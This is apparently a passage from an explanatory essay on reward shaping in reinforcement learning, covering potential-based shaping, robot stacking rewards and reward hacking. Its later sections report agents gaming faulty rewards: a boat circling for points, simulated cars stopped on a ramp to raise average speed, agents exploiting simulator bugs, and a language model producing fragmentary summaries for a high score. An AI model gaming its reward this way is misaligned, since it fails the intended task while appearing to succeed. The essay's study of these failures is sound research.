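Designers rarely know V*, but the theorem doesn't require it. Ng and colleagues tested rough potentials in a grid where the agent has to get from one corner to the opposite one. Each move gives a reward of -1 and succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the agent moves in a random direction. If each attempt brings the agent about 0.8 of a square closer, a state eight squares from the goal should take about ten moves. So they set Φ to minus the distance divided by 0.8, and also tried half that value. Laud and DeJong note that these experiments showed faster learning.

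In an open grid, though, this potential contains most of the solution. Anyone who can write down the distance to the goal can also write the policy "move towards the goal". A second grid is better evidence that a potential can help without doing this. There the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Klassen gives the potential as

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of subgoals the agent has reached and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. If t is 50, the potential is −45 before the first flag, −35 after it and −25 after the second. The designer needs only a rough idea of how long the task takes and a way to count flags. The formula contains no information about where the flags are or how to get to them.

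Laud and DeJong's idea of the reward horizon helps explain why this works. With V* as the potential, the horizon is one step. With a potential that counts flags, it is roughly the distance to the next flag, which is shorter than the whole route. Laud and DeJong call the set of states that the best policy visits the critical region. An agent with a short horizon can work out the right action in one state of this region, move on to the next, and never explore most of the states outside it.

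They tested the idea on a simulated two-legged walker that took about thirty actions per episode and had to cover as much ground as possible. They used the best shaping reward from their earlier work and varied only how soon the agent received it. In the delayed versions, the agent got nothing for several actions and then the average of the shaping rewards for that interval.

| When the agent received shaping | Episodes until it walked 11 metres on average |
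|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

Each figure is the average of ten runs. The designer's knowledge was the same in the first three rows, so the differences between them come from how the agent received it. Averaging delays the information and makes it less specific, because the agent can't tell which of the fifteen actions was good. The full benefit of shaping was a factor of five, far less than for the lock.

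### When shaping provably saves experience

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) looks for conditions under which a rough estimate of the values is certain to speed up learning, which a faster learning curve in one simulation can't show. The designer supplies an estimate Ṽ(s) for each state and a factor β large enough that V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) everywhere. A β of 1.5 means that no state is worth more than 1.5 times its estimate.

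Their algorithm explores by adding a bonus to each action's value that shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. It multiplies the bonus by a quantity based on Ṽ, so the agent explores less in states that the designer thinks are poor. It also caps its estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s).

Suppose an agent is at a maze junction worth 0.8 under the best policy, and the right turn leads to the goal. The designer estimates that the state to the left is worth 0.2. With β = 1.5, that state is worth at most 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. Once the agent has visited the junction enough times to learn where the left turn leads, it stops turning left and never has to explore the part of the maze beyond. If the designer is less certain and β has to be 5, the cap rises to 1, which is too high to rule out the left turn.

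The researchers measure learning by regret, the total reward an agent misses while it is still learning. The main term in their upper limit on regret is proportional to

H × βṼ_max × √(S_left × A × T)

H is the length of an episode, Ṽ_max is the highest estimate, A is the number of actions, T is the number of episodes, and S_left is the number of states that the estimate can't rule out. An estimate that rules out three quarters of the states therefore halves the main term. The full limit also has a term for discovering which actions to avoid, but that term grows only with the logarithm of T.

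The gains therefore depend on the environment. In the simulations, shaping helped most in a maze where the agent started in the middle and the whole right-hand side was irrelevant. It helped less in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. Poor estimates slowed learning badly in corridors with only a few routes to the goal, but did little damage in an open grid unless they were very poor.

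These results support the reply that a designer doesn't need a perfect value function, but they provide less evidence about how hard it is to get a good enough one. In the simulations, the researchers made each estimate by multiplying the true V* by random factors, which required solving the maze first. *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (2025) describes an algorithm that doesn't need V*, because it learns upper and lower limits on the values from data recorded beforehand. The proof by Gupta and colleagues is for their own algorithm, which uses the estimate to set bonuses and caps, so it doesn't directly cover a designer who adds F to the reward and runs a standard algorithm.

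Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, studied tasks in which the agent tries to maximise its average reward per step. They measured a task's difficulty by how much reward the agent must forgo, compared with earning the maximum at every step, to get from one state to another. The measure uses the policy that forgoes the least and the pair of states for which that loss is greatest. In a large class of tasks, potential-based shaping can lower or raise this measure by at most a factor of two.

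A round trip shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose an agent loses 90 units of reward going from state A to state B and 10 coming back. A potential that is higher at B reduces the loss on the way out and increases the loss on the way back by the same amount. The total is still 100, so the larger of the two losses can't be less than 50. Dai and Walter's limit applies to the worst case in one family of algorithms, and it assumes that shaped rewards stay within the original range. It doesn't contradict the larger savings that Gupta and colleagues found, since their algorithm uses the designer's estimate to identify states to avoid. But it does show that adding a potential to the reward can't make every task easy for every learner.

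### A head start in the agent's estimates

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives a simpler way to understand potential-based shaping. It compares two agents that learn a table of action values from the same experiences. The first agent receives shaping rewards and starts its estimates at Q₀(s, a). The second receives only the task reward r and starts its estimates at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s).

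Both agents use Q-learning, which corrects an estimate by comparing it with the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. For the second agent, the first error is

r + γ max (Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)) − (Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s))

Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, so it can come out of the maximum:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q₀(s′, a′) − Q₀(s, a)

This is the same as the first agent's error, with its shaping reward included. The two agents therefore make the same correction, so their estimates still differ by Φ(s), and the same argument applies to the next correction. Because this difference is the same for every action in a given state, the agents behave alike if they choose according to the differences between action values. Most of the usual methods do, including always taking the action with the highest estimated value, or taking it except for an occasional random action. Wiewiora's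 result also extends to Sarsa(λ), the algorithm that Randløv's cyclist used.

A fixed potential acts as a first guess at the values, which the agent corrects as it learns. If the agent stores its values in a table, potential-based shaping is another way to follow Sutton and Barto's advice to put hints in the initial value function, and Wiewiora recommends writing the guess directly into the table instead. Starting values are harder to set in a neural network, so a shaping reward can be more convenient there.

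The equivalence also shows how a potential can slow an agent down. Wiewiora warns that if the starting estimates are too low, the time the agent needs to find the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. The agent may settle for the first action that turns out better than its estimate. If the estimates are too high and actions have predictable results, the time grows only polynomially, because each action turns out worse than estimated and the agent goes on to try another.

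Even using the optimal value function V* as the potential doesn't protect against bad starting values. Müller and Kudenko tested this in a 25-by-25 grid, where the agent had to cross from one corner to the other. When all the value estimates started at 1 or at −1, the agent hadn't converged after 100,000 training steps. With a start of 1, it had to try every action in a state before it could tell which was best. With a start of −1, a bad action with a penalty smaller than 1 looked better than the untried ones, so the agent kept repeating it. When the estimates started at zero, the agent learned quickly but took much longer to settle, because an untried action looked as good as the best one. By their analysis, the ideal start is slightly below zero.

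One proposal is to add a constant to the potential so that it suits the agent's initial value estimates. This keeps the designer's ranking of the states, but the potential must still be zero where an episode ends, so the constant changes the reward for every final move. If the constant is large, the agent may rush to end the episode in any way it can, or avoid ending it even by reaching the goal. The designer therefore has to understand the learning algorithm as well as the task, though choosing one constant doesn't require knowing the solution.

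Parr points out that even a terrible potential does limited damage, because the best policy stays the same. That is reassuring if the agent can keep learning until it finds that policy. In practice, training stops when time or money runs out, and a bad potential may leave the agent with a worse policy at that point than it would have had without shaping.

### Preserving a faulty task reward

By the theorem, potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the task reward, whether or not the designer wants that policy. If the stunts of Cook's simulated bicycle are optimal for a reward for staying upright, they remain optimal whatever potential the designer adds. If a straight ride and a winding ride are equally good under the task reward, potential-based shaping can't make the straight one better. Müller and Kudenko similarly point out that the incentive to finish at the goal has to come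 from the task reward, because a potential can't create it.

To remove the stunts, the designer has to deliberately change which policy is best, for example by penalizing handlebar movement. This penalty is part of the goal, even though it may appear in the same formula as the shaping rewards. The theorem doesn't determine how large the penalty should be. If it is too small, the stunts continue, and if it is too large, the bicycle may fall because the agent won't steer.

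This may be why accounts of the theorem's influence differ so much. Parr tells students that everybody changed how they do shaping after the 1999 paper. Gupta and colleagues write that designers rarely use unbiased potential-based shaping in practice and usually craft rewards by hand, accepting that these may change the best policy. A designer who trusts the task reward and only wants faster learning can use a potential without worrying that a bicycle agent will learn to ride in circles for the added reward. But many designers are still deciding what the task reward should be, which is most of their work, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

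## Stacking two Lego bricks

A designer who can't write a controller for a robot arm may still know that the arm must reach for an object, grasp it, carry it somewhere and put it down. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind turned a list of steps like these into a reward for a simulated arm that had to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. They reported the rewards that failed as well as the one that worked.

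The arm had six joints and a hand with three fingers. The policy set a speed for each of these nine parts twenty times a second. An episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, so the policy set 1,350 speeds per attempt. The agent's inputs included the angle and speed of every joint, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the distance from each brick to the point where the fingertips would meet. The agent could have worked out those distances from the other inputs, but it needed two to three times as much experience when the researchers left out the vector from the hand to the brick. As with the bicycle, the designers supplied some of their knowledge through the choice of inputs.

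### Four rewards for one task

The simplest reward was 1 at every step when the first brick was on top of the second, and 0 otherwise. Sparse rewards of this kind were enough for either half of the task, lifting a brick from the table or stacking a brick already in the hand. Even then, the result depended on how often the algorithm updated its neural networks. With one update per step, the agent had made no visible progress at stacking the brick in its hand after a million steps, while with forty, the first successful policies appeared after 200,000 steps. A designer who saw only the failed runs might have rewritten the reward even though it wasn't the problem.

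The sparse reward was unlikely to be enough for the whole task, so the researchers added rewards for the steps in between. At each step, the agent earned the highest amount that applied:

| What the arm has achieved | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| The hand is approaching the first brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| The fingertips are around the first brick | 0.125 |
| The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
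| The arm is carrying it towards the second brick | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| The first brick is on the second | 1.0 |

The two rewards for approaching vary smoothly with distance. While the arm holds the brick, the agent earns

0.25 + 0.25 × (1 − tanh²(wd))

where d is the distance from the brick to the spot where it belongs and w is a constant that sets how quickly the reward falls off. The function tanh is 0 when d is 0 and levels off at 1 for large distances. If w is 10 per metre, a brick 10 cm from its spot earns about 0.36 per step, and a brick 2 cm away earns 0.49. In the formula printed in the paper's appendix, the position of the hand appears where the position of that spot should be. This is presumably a misprint, but the same slip in the code would pay the agent nearly 0.5 for holding the brick anywhere.

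Popov and colleagues compared four versions of the reward. With only the reward for stacking, the agent made no progress. When they added a reward for grasping, it learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding a reward for reaching the brick made it grasp much sooner, but it still didn't learn to stack. The agent learned to stack the bricks only with the full version, which added the two distance rewards.

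Without the distance rewards, an agent holding the brick earns 0.25 wherever it moves, so it has to find the second brick by chance. In Laud and DeJong's terms, the reward horizon after a grasp is the whole path to the second brick. A reward that rises with every centimetre of progress shortens that horizon to a few steps.

With the full reward, the agent learned the task in fewer than 10 million steps, which sixteen robots could complete in under ten hours. The trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions, though the paper doesn't attribute this figure to a specific version of the reward. The success rate was 99.2% for grasping alone and 98.2% for stacking a brick already in the hand.

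Despite this result, Popov and colleagues warn that a suitable reward for a task with several steps is often not obvious and may take considerable effort and experimentation to find. They also warn that shaping usually changes which policy is best, and that in a complex task a small mistake can stop the agent from learning altogether. They add that a real robot may lack the information the reward depends on. The simulator provides the exact positions of the bricks, but a laboratory would need extra equipment, such as a camera system to locate the bricks and a contact sensor on the lower one.

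### What went wrong during the design

The researchers list three unexpected failures. In one, the agent learned a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. The reward for grasping depends on the height of the brick and not on how the hand holds it, so a grip that gets in the way of the second brick gets the same reward as a good one. A better grip would lead to a higher return, since stacking gives a reward of 1.0 per step, but an agent that already has a bad grip must put the brick down, lose its 0.25 per step, and try again to discover this. The designer could reward only suitable grips, but would first have to work out which ones they are.

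In another failure, the agent grasped the brick but did not stack it. The paper's explanation is that the agent would lose the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. The published definitions suggest how this could happen. The brick counts as grasped when it is at least 3 cm above the table, a height the researchers say it can reach only if the arm is holding it. A brick resting on another brick must therefore be lower than 3 cm. As the arm lowers the brick into place, the reward can fall from nearly 0.5 to 0.125 before the brick is close enough to count as stacked. The agent can also lose the grasping reward by letting go too early.

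Some simplified arithmetic shows when holding on is the better choice. Suppose that hovering with the brick above its spot pays 0.5 per step, a successful release pays 1.0 per step, and a failed release leaves the agent with 0.125 per step for having its hand near the brick. Suppose also that letting go takes no time, that the agent doesn't discount later rewards, and that it can't pick up the brick again after a failure. If p is the probability of success, letting go pays when

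p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 0.125 > 0.5

which means that p must be more than 0.375/0.875, or about 43%. An agent that succeeds one time in ten would average only 0.21 per step after letting go. It therefore does better to hover, and as long as it hovers it gets no practice at letting go.

The threshold is lower if the agent can recover. With 100 steps left, a success gains 100 × 0.5 = 50 points. If the agent needs 40 steps to pick up the brick and bring it back, and earns 0.125 per step meanwhile, a failure loses 40 × 0.375 = 15 points. Letting go therefore raises the expected reward if it succeeds more than 15/65, or about 23%, of the time.

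The same simplified calculation gives lower thresholds for the less detailed rewards. With rewards for grasping and stacking only, the agent gets 0.25 for holding the brick and nothing for a failed release, so the threshold is 25%. Adding the reward for reaching lowers it to 14%. The version that solved the task has the highest threshold because its reward for moving the brick towards its spot also rewards the agent for keeping it hovering there. That version can still work because a brick just above its spot is easier to place than one held elsewhere, which makes success more likely. The designer could reduce the threshold to 20% by lowering the maximum reward for hovering from 0.5 to 0.3, but the agent would then gain only 0.05 per step by carrying the brick all the way to its spot. Potential-based shaping would avoid this trade-off by rewarding progress rather than each step the agent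 spends hovering.

### Three accounts of the flipped brick

In the best-known failure, the agent flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. Popov and colleagues mention this only briefly, attributing it to a grasping reward calculated from the wrong reference point on the brick. Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google Brain, identifies that point as the bottom face in his essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018). Flipping the brick raised that face, so the agent could earn the reward for height without picking the brick up.

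Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues give a slightly different account in a 2020 DeepMind blog post, *Specification gaming*. They say the agent earned a reward for the height of the brick's bottom face when the agent was not touching the brick. They consider this a faulty description of the final outcome, and say a fuller one would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

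These accounts suggest different repairs. If the faulty reward was for grasping, according to the original paper, it shouldn't require the brick to line up with the other one, because the arm hasn't carried it there yet. The designer could instead measure the height of the brick's centre, which is about the same whichever way up the brick lies. The condition about not touching is also hard to reconcile with a reward for grasping, since a hand has to touch a brick to hold it. In the paper, which is the first-hand source, the flip resulted from a mistake in a hint, like the reward that taught the simulated cyclist to ride in circles. The brick did have to go up, but the designers measured its height at a point that the agent could also raise by flipping the brick.

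### The work of tuning

Irpan describes two responses to such a failure. The designer can reward only a finished stack, which often makes the task too hard to learn, or keep "adding new reward terms and tweaking coefficients" until the agent learns the right behaviour. Irpan calls the second approach a very unfulfilling fight. He accepts that it is sometimes necessary, but writes that he never felt he had learned anything by doing it.

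Irpan didn't know how long the Lego reward had taken to design, but he guessed "a lot" from the number of terms and coefficients. The full reward contains about thirteen numbers: four reward levels, two constants for the distance formulas, the height at which a brick counts as grasped, and three dimensions for each of the two boxes that define reaching and stacking. His guess is weak evidence of how many hours the design took, since some of those numbers may have been easy to choose. Popov and colleagues don't report how many versions they tried.

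Checking each change takes many training runs, because one run doesn't show whether a reward is good. In one of Irpan's tests, an agent had to balance a pendulum, which is a far simpler task than stacking bricks and had a well-shaped reward. Three of ten runs failed, although they differed only in their random starting conditions. Popov and colleagues trained ten agents for each condition they compared. Trying two alternatives for each of the thirteen numbers, one change at a time and with ten agents for each, would take 260 training runs.

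### An outline of the policy

The successful reward is in effect an outline of the policy. Its reward levels show that the arm should go to the first brick, lift it, carry it to the second and put it down, in that order. The outline leaves out the 1,350 joint speeds, how to close the fingers, and what to do when the brick slips. The Lego reward therefore contains less of the solution than the lock's reward for each digit, but more than Martin's reward for the robot arm, which specified only where the joints should end up.

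The claim that a workable reward must contain as much information as the policy is only partly true here. The steps are common knowledge, and the agent learned the motor commands. But the designers also had to make lowering the brick earn more reward than holding it, which someone writing a controller would not have to do.

### Starting near the end of the task

Popov and colleagues also tried to help the agent without changing the reward. They started some episodes further along in the task, in what they call instructive states, instead of always starting with both bricks on the table.

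In a simple version, some episodes started with the brick already in the hand. This improved the results of all three shaped rewards, but the sparse reward still failed. Some agents could now solve the full task with rewards for grasping and stacking only, and agents with the full reward learned faster and more reliably.

In a more thorough version, the researchers ran a controller that could already stack the bricks for a random number of steps, then let the learning agent take over from wherever the arm was. With only the sparse reward, all the agents learned a robust policy within 1 million steps, or less than an hour on sixteen robots, compared with up to 10 million steps for the full shaped reward.

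The lock shows why this works. An agent that starts with nine correct digits entered has one chance in four of opening it. Once it has learned the tenth digit, it can start from eight correct digits and learn the ninth, and so on back to the first. Similarly, an agent that starts with the brick just above its spot will sometimes stack it by accident, and can then learn to reach that position from further back.

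The agent gets this reward only for a finished stack, so it gains nothing by holding or flipping the brick. But the designer has to supply the starting states, which here required a controller that could already do the task. The paper doesn't explain where that controller came from, but the researchers had managed to train one from the ordinary starting position only by shaping the reward. The experiment therefore shows how to avoid shaping once a working controller exists. Without one, a person could guide the arm to supply the starting states, but would then have to perform the task instead of writing a shaped reward.

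The version with the brick already in the hand needs less setup. In a simulator, the designer only has to define one more starting position, but on a real robot, a person or a machine has to put the brick in the hand before each of those episodes.

### Centimetre thresholds for awkward shapes

*Beyond Pick-and-Place* (Lee, Devin et al., 2021) extended the staged reward to objects that are harder to grasp and balance. In its benchmark, RGB Stacking, a robot arm has 20 seconds to put a red object on a blue one, with a green one in the way. The researchers made the objects by stretching cubes, slanting them or giving them extra sides. They tested each policy on five fixed sets of three objects.

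Even the task metric took some work to write. Lee and colleagues remark that everyone can understand what a stack looks like, but that it is "surprisingly difficult to define" for many different shapes. On the real robots, the gripper had to be open, and the centre of the red object had to be more than 2.5 cm above the centre of the blue one and within 3 cm of it horizontally. The researchers set no upper limit on the height because one red object was 15 cm long and might stand on end. They counted only stacks that were still there at the end of the episode, since the red object could rest on the blue one briefly and then fall off. In simulation they used a different definition because they could check directly which objects were touching.

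For training in simulation, they wrote a shaped reward with five stages. At each step the agent earns

(k + R)/5

where k is the number of stages below the current one and R is a score between 0 and 1 for progress within it. The current stage is the highest one with a score above 0.1. For comparison, the researchers also wrote a controller by hand, and its steps are nearly the same:

| Stage | What the reward measures | What the controller does |
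|---|---|---|
| Reach and grasp | The gripper nears the red object, mostly within the last 15 cm, and closes | Moves the open gripper to the red object and closes it |
| Lift | The red object rises from 5.5 to 10 cm above the basket | Raises the gripper to 20 cm |
| Hover | The red object comes within 1 cm of a point 4 cm above the blue one | Moves above the blue object, then down to 3 cm above it |
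| Stack | The red object is within 3 cm of the blue one horizontally and within 1 cm of the right height | Opens the gripper |
| Leave | The gripper moves to about 10 cm above the red object | Raises the gripper to 30 cm |

The "leave" stage addresses the agent's failure to let go. Lee and colleagues describe it as forcing the agent to release the object, though it only rewards the agent for doing so. Holding the red object in the right place earns 0.8 per step, and leaving it there earns up to 1.0. By the published formula, a red object that slips off and lands 5 cm to the side still earns about 0.53, because the score for hovering doesn't depend on whether the gripper is holding anything. Under the same simplifications as before, letting go increases the expected reward only if it succeeds more than about 57% of the time, which is a stricter condition than for the Lego bricks. But the agent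 has to place the object accurately to earn the 0.8, so most releases should succeed.

### The same outline as a reward and as a script

The reward and the hand-written controller follow the same outline, so they can be compared on the same task. In simulation, the controller succeeded in 43.1% of attempts on the five test sets. Four people steering the arm with game pads succeeded in 46.6%. Agents trained with the shaped reward on those same objects, and given their exact positions and orientations, succeeded in 79.3%.

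The real robots had only cameras and their own joint readings, so Lee and colleagues trained a further policy to imitate the simulated agents from images. It succeeded in 67.9% of attempts on average, compared with 51.2% for the controller. The averages hide large differences between the sets:

| Objects | Hand-written controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two rectangular blocks | 84.9% | 85.1% |
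| A nearly cylindrical object that rolls off easily | 77.6% | 71.9% |
| A long object on a slanted one | 34.4% | 61.0% |
| A blue object that the robot may have to tip over first | 23.0% | 48.8% |
| A red object with slanted sides, on one that can roll | 36.3% | 72.8% |

For the two rectangular blocks, the outline is nearly the whole solution, and the designer gained almost nothing by turning it into a reward. The learned policy did much better where the outline was incomplete. When the blue object lies with a sloping face up, the robot may have to use the red one to tip it over. Neither the reward nor the controller includes this step, but the agent could discover it by trial and error because a finished stack earned a higher reward.

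The comparison leaves open whether a different controller could do as well as the learned policy. Lee and colleagues tuned theirs carefully but had it ignore the objects' shape and orientation, to find out how far a robot could get without that information. A designer could add a routine for tipping over the blue object, but each new shape would take more work, whereas the reward stays the same. The controller had one advantage on the real robots, because it received estimates of the objects' positions from a tracking system and the learned policy did not.

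The shaped reward was useful mainly for getting the first successes. Lee and colleagues later trained new policies on recordings of real robots, with a reward of 1 for a stack and 0 otherwise. The recordings came from a policy that succeeded in about 70% of attempts, and the best new policy reached 81.6%. As with the Lego bricks, a sparse reward was enough once the agent had plenty of successful stacks to learn from. The quality of the recordings mattered, though. A policy trained the same way on recordings of the hand-written controller succeeded in only 43.4% of attempts, less often than the controller itself.

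### Separate rewards for separate steps

In *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues kept the components of the 2021 reward but stopped combining them into one number. They used six tasks: opening the gripper, grasping, lifting, placing, stacking, and stacking followed by moving the gripper at least 10 cm away. Each task had its own reward and policy, and during practice a scheduler decided which policies to run and in what order.

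The method comes from *Learning by Playing* (2018), which describes a simulated arm that learned to stack objects and tidy a table. The designers defined each task by a sparse reward that was easy to write, and used one set of auxiliary rewards for all the tasks.

With separate rewards, the stacking policy gets no reward for hovering, so it doesn't have to trade hovering off against letting go. The other policies still help it. If the scheduler runs the lifting policy first, the stacking policy starts with an object already in the gripper. The agent thus reaches states it can learn from without anyone supplying a working controller. The designers still have to list the steps and choose the thresholds, but they no longer have to balance the rewards for different steps.

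Lampe and colleagues trained on real robots, without a simulator or demonstrations. Their final policy succeeded in 96% of attempts on the same five sets of objects, compared with 82% for the best earlier policy. It also used force-sensor readings, which the 2021 policies lacked, so the improvement can't be attributed to the rewards alone. The training data came from about 400,000 episodes of up to 20 seconds each, or as much as 2,200 hours of robot time.

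In a simulated test, the researchers trained agents on a fixed set of 40,000 recorded episodes. An agent trained on separate rewards learned to stack consistently, but one trained on the single combined reward from 2021 could not. Since the 2021 agents had learned from that combined reward by practising in a simulator, the result suggests that a single reward works less well when an agent can't gather new experience.

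On the real robots, an agent that learned from the recorded episodes with only the final sparse reward succeeded in 74% of attempts, while one that learned all six tasks from the same episodes succeeded in 86%. Much of the benefit of the intermediate tasks therefore came from the data they had already produced rather than from their rewards.

In *Game On*, Zhang, Lampe and colleagues (2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model that accepts text and images, to propose tasks for a simulated arm with three coloured blocks and to outline the steps for each task. One of its plans for a three-block tower was to reach for the blue block, lift it, move it above the green one and open the gripper, then stack the red block on the blue one in the same way.

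People still wrote the reward for each step. Zhang and colleagues chose block stacking partly because it was narrow enough for "manual reward design", and they also defined the rewards for the tasks they added, such as building a pyramid. They left automatically written rewards for later work because they thought agents could still too easily exploit cases where such a reward scored a failure as a success.

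## Intermediate rewards collected for their own sake

A robot arm that holds a Lego brick above its target position earns reward for progress without finishing the task. A boat in a video game earned far more reward in the same way, and language models can do it too if designers reward each step of their reasoning.

### A boat race without a finish

CoastRunners is a video game in which boats race around a course. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for moving along the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), its researchers trained an agent on the game's score because they assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

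The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It circled there, timing its turns to hit each target as it reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

The designer could add a bonus for finishing, but would have to choose its size. Suppose each target is worth 10 points, a boat that races properly hits 40 targets in two minutes, and a circling boat hits three every six seconds. In two minutes, the circling boat earns 600 points and the racing boat earns 400, so the bonus must be more than 200. If an episode can last ten minutes, the circling boat can earn 3,000 points, and the bonus must be more than 2,600. A designer who doesn't know about the lagoon can't work out either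 figure. Rewarding each target only once is a better repair, because the lagoon's three targets then give the boat only 30 points however long it stays there.

The sources disagree about whether this was reward shaping. Krakovna and colleagues call the points a shaping reward that changed the best policy, and Irpan also uses the boat as an example of a shaped reward that went wrong. By OpenAI's account, though, the points came from the game itself. They worked like a shaping reward, since a boat that follows the route hits targets on the way, but there was no separate reward for finishing.

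If the game's score is the task reward, circling is the best policy, and potential-based shaping would preserve it. If the points are only a hint, the designer can turn them into a potential, such as the number of different targets hit so far. But every policy would then earn the same unless there is also a reward for finishing. Irpan suggests a reward of 1 for finishing within a given time and 0 otherwise.

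### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Reward hacking has so far meant earning high reward in a way that fails the intended task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make this exact by comparing two rewards. The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the proxy is the reward on which the agent trains. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, the pair is hackable when there are two policies π and π′ for which

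J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

In the boat race, π finishes the course and π′ circles in the lagoon. The proxy is unhackable if switching from one policy to another never raises the proxy return while lowering the true return.

One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot only chooses which rooms to clean. Any set of rooms that scores higher than another on this proxy is worth at least as much to the owner.

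Small errors in the weights can also matter. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

Even the safe proxy fails once the robot can choose at random which rooms to clean. Under the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, a robot that always cleans only the attic gets a reward of 1, and its work is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time, gets a reward of only 0.5, but its work is worth 1.5.

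Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that depend on how often the policy takes each action in each state. An agent can vary those weights by small amounts if it can choose actions randomly. Across all policies that allow random choices, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

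Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount. Giving 1 point for each correct digit of the lock can change that ranking, even though the best policy is still to open the lock. An agent that always enters nine correct digits and a wrong tenth scores 9 points. An agent that opens the lock one time in ten, and otherwise gets every digit wrong, averages 1.1 points without discounting. The shaped reward therefore ranks the agent that never opens the lock far above the one that sometimes does.

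The definition is strict because it counts disagreements between policies that training may never reach. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave open whether a hackable proxy can be safe if the agent optimises it only a little. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy gets. The boat fits this definition too, if human players with higher scores also tend to race better.

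### Stronger agents and faulty rewards

Krakovna and colleagues argue that correct rewards may matter more as learning algorithms improve, because a better algorithm might find an intricate loophole that a worse one would miss. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, later tested this idea with nine faulty proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different capability on each proxy and measured the true reward. They made agents more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

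In one traffic simulation, the agent controls cars that have to merge onto a highway. The true reward favors short journeys, but the proxy favors a high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with large networks stopped their cars on the ramp.

A simple case shows how stopping a car can increase the reward. Ten cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and would have to slow to 25 to let another merge. If it merges, all eleven travel at 25. If it stops, ten travel at 30 and one at 0, for an average of 27.3. Speed is normally a sign of progress towards a destination, but here the agent gets a higher proxy return by keeping the people in one car from ever arriving.

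The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of them it fell suddenly, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour, so tests on smaller networks would have given a designer little warning. Choosing the wrong thing to measure lowered the true reward more often than choosing the wrong coefficients. It fell for four of the five proxies that measured a different quantity or only part of the right one, but for only one of the four that measured the right quantities and weighted them wrongly. The researchers built all nine proxies themselves, so these counts can't show how common each fault is.

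In Riverraid, a faulty proxy did no harm. The true reward was the game's score, while the proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks shot less, but they flew so well that they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. Some agents, however, survived by exploiting a bug that held the plane at the start of the level.

### Getting stuck instead of cheating

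Irpan considers reward hacking the exception. More often, he writes, an agent settles into behaviour that earns less than the intended behaviour would, because it hasn't explored enough. His example is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that can move only forwards or backwards and earns reward for its speed. In one run, it learned to travel on its back.

Irpan guesses that the agent first found that falling forward earned more reward than standing still, and then that a sudden push turned the fall into a backflip, which earned a bit more. By then it was probably easier to learn to move forward upside down than to get up and run.

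A designer can tell the two failures apart by comparing the return from the learned behavior with the return from the intended one. Circling in the lagoon earns the boat more than racing, so a better learning algorithm would make it circle more reliably. The cheetah that moves on its back would earn more by running, so a better algorithm could get it onto its feet with the same reward. Intermediate rewards can cause either failure. The Lego arm that hovered with its brick was stuck like the cheetah, since stacking the brick would have earned more.

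Irpan was writing in 2018, and reward hacking may become more common relative to agents getting stuck as algorithms improve. Skalse and colleagues mention a 2021 paper in which a HalfCheetah agent learned to cartwheel and outperformed earlier agents by so much that it broke the simulator.

### Rewarding the answer or the steps

Language models can also exploit a faulty reward. Irpan describes a 2017 project in which the software company Salesforce trained a model to summarise articles, using an automatic measure of quality as the reward. The model got the highest score, but its summaries broke down into fragments such as "In 11 races" and "The race", and the company used a different model.

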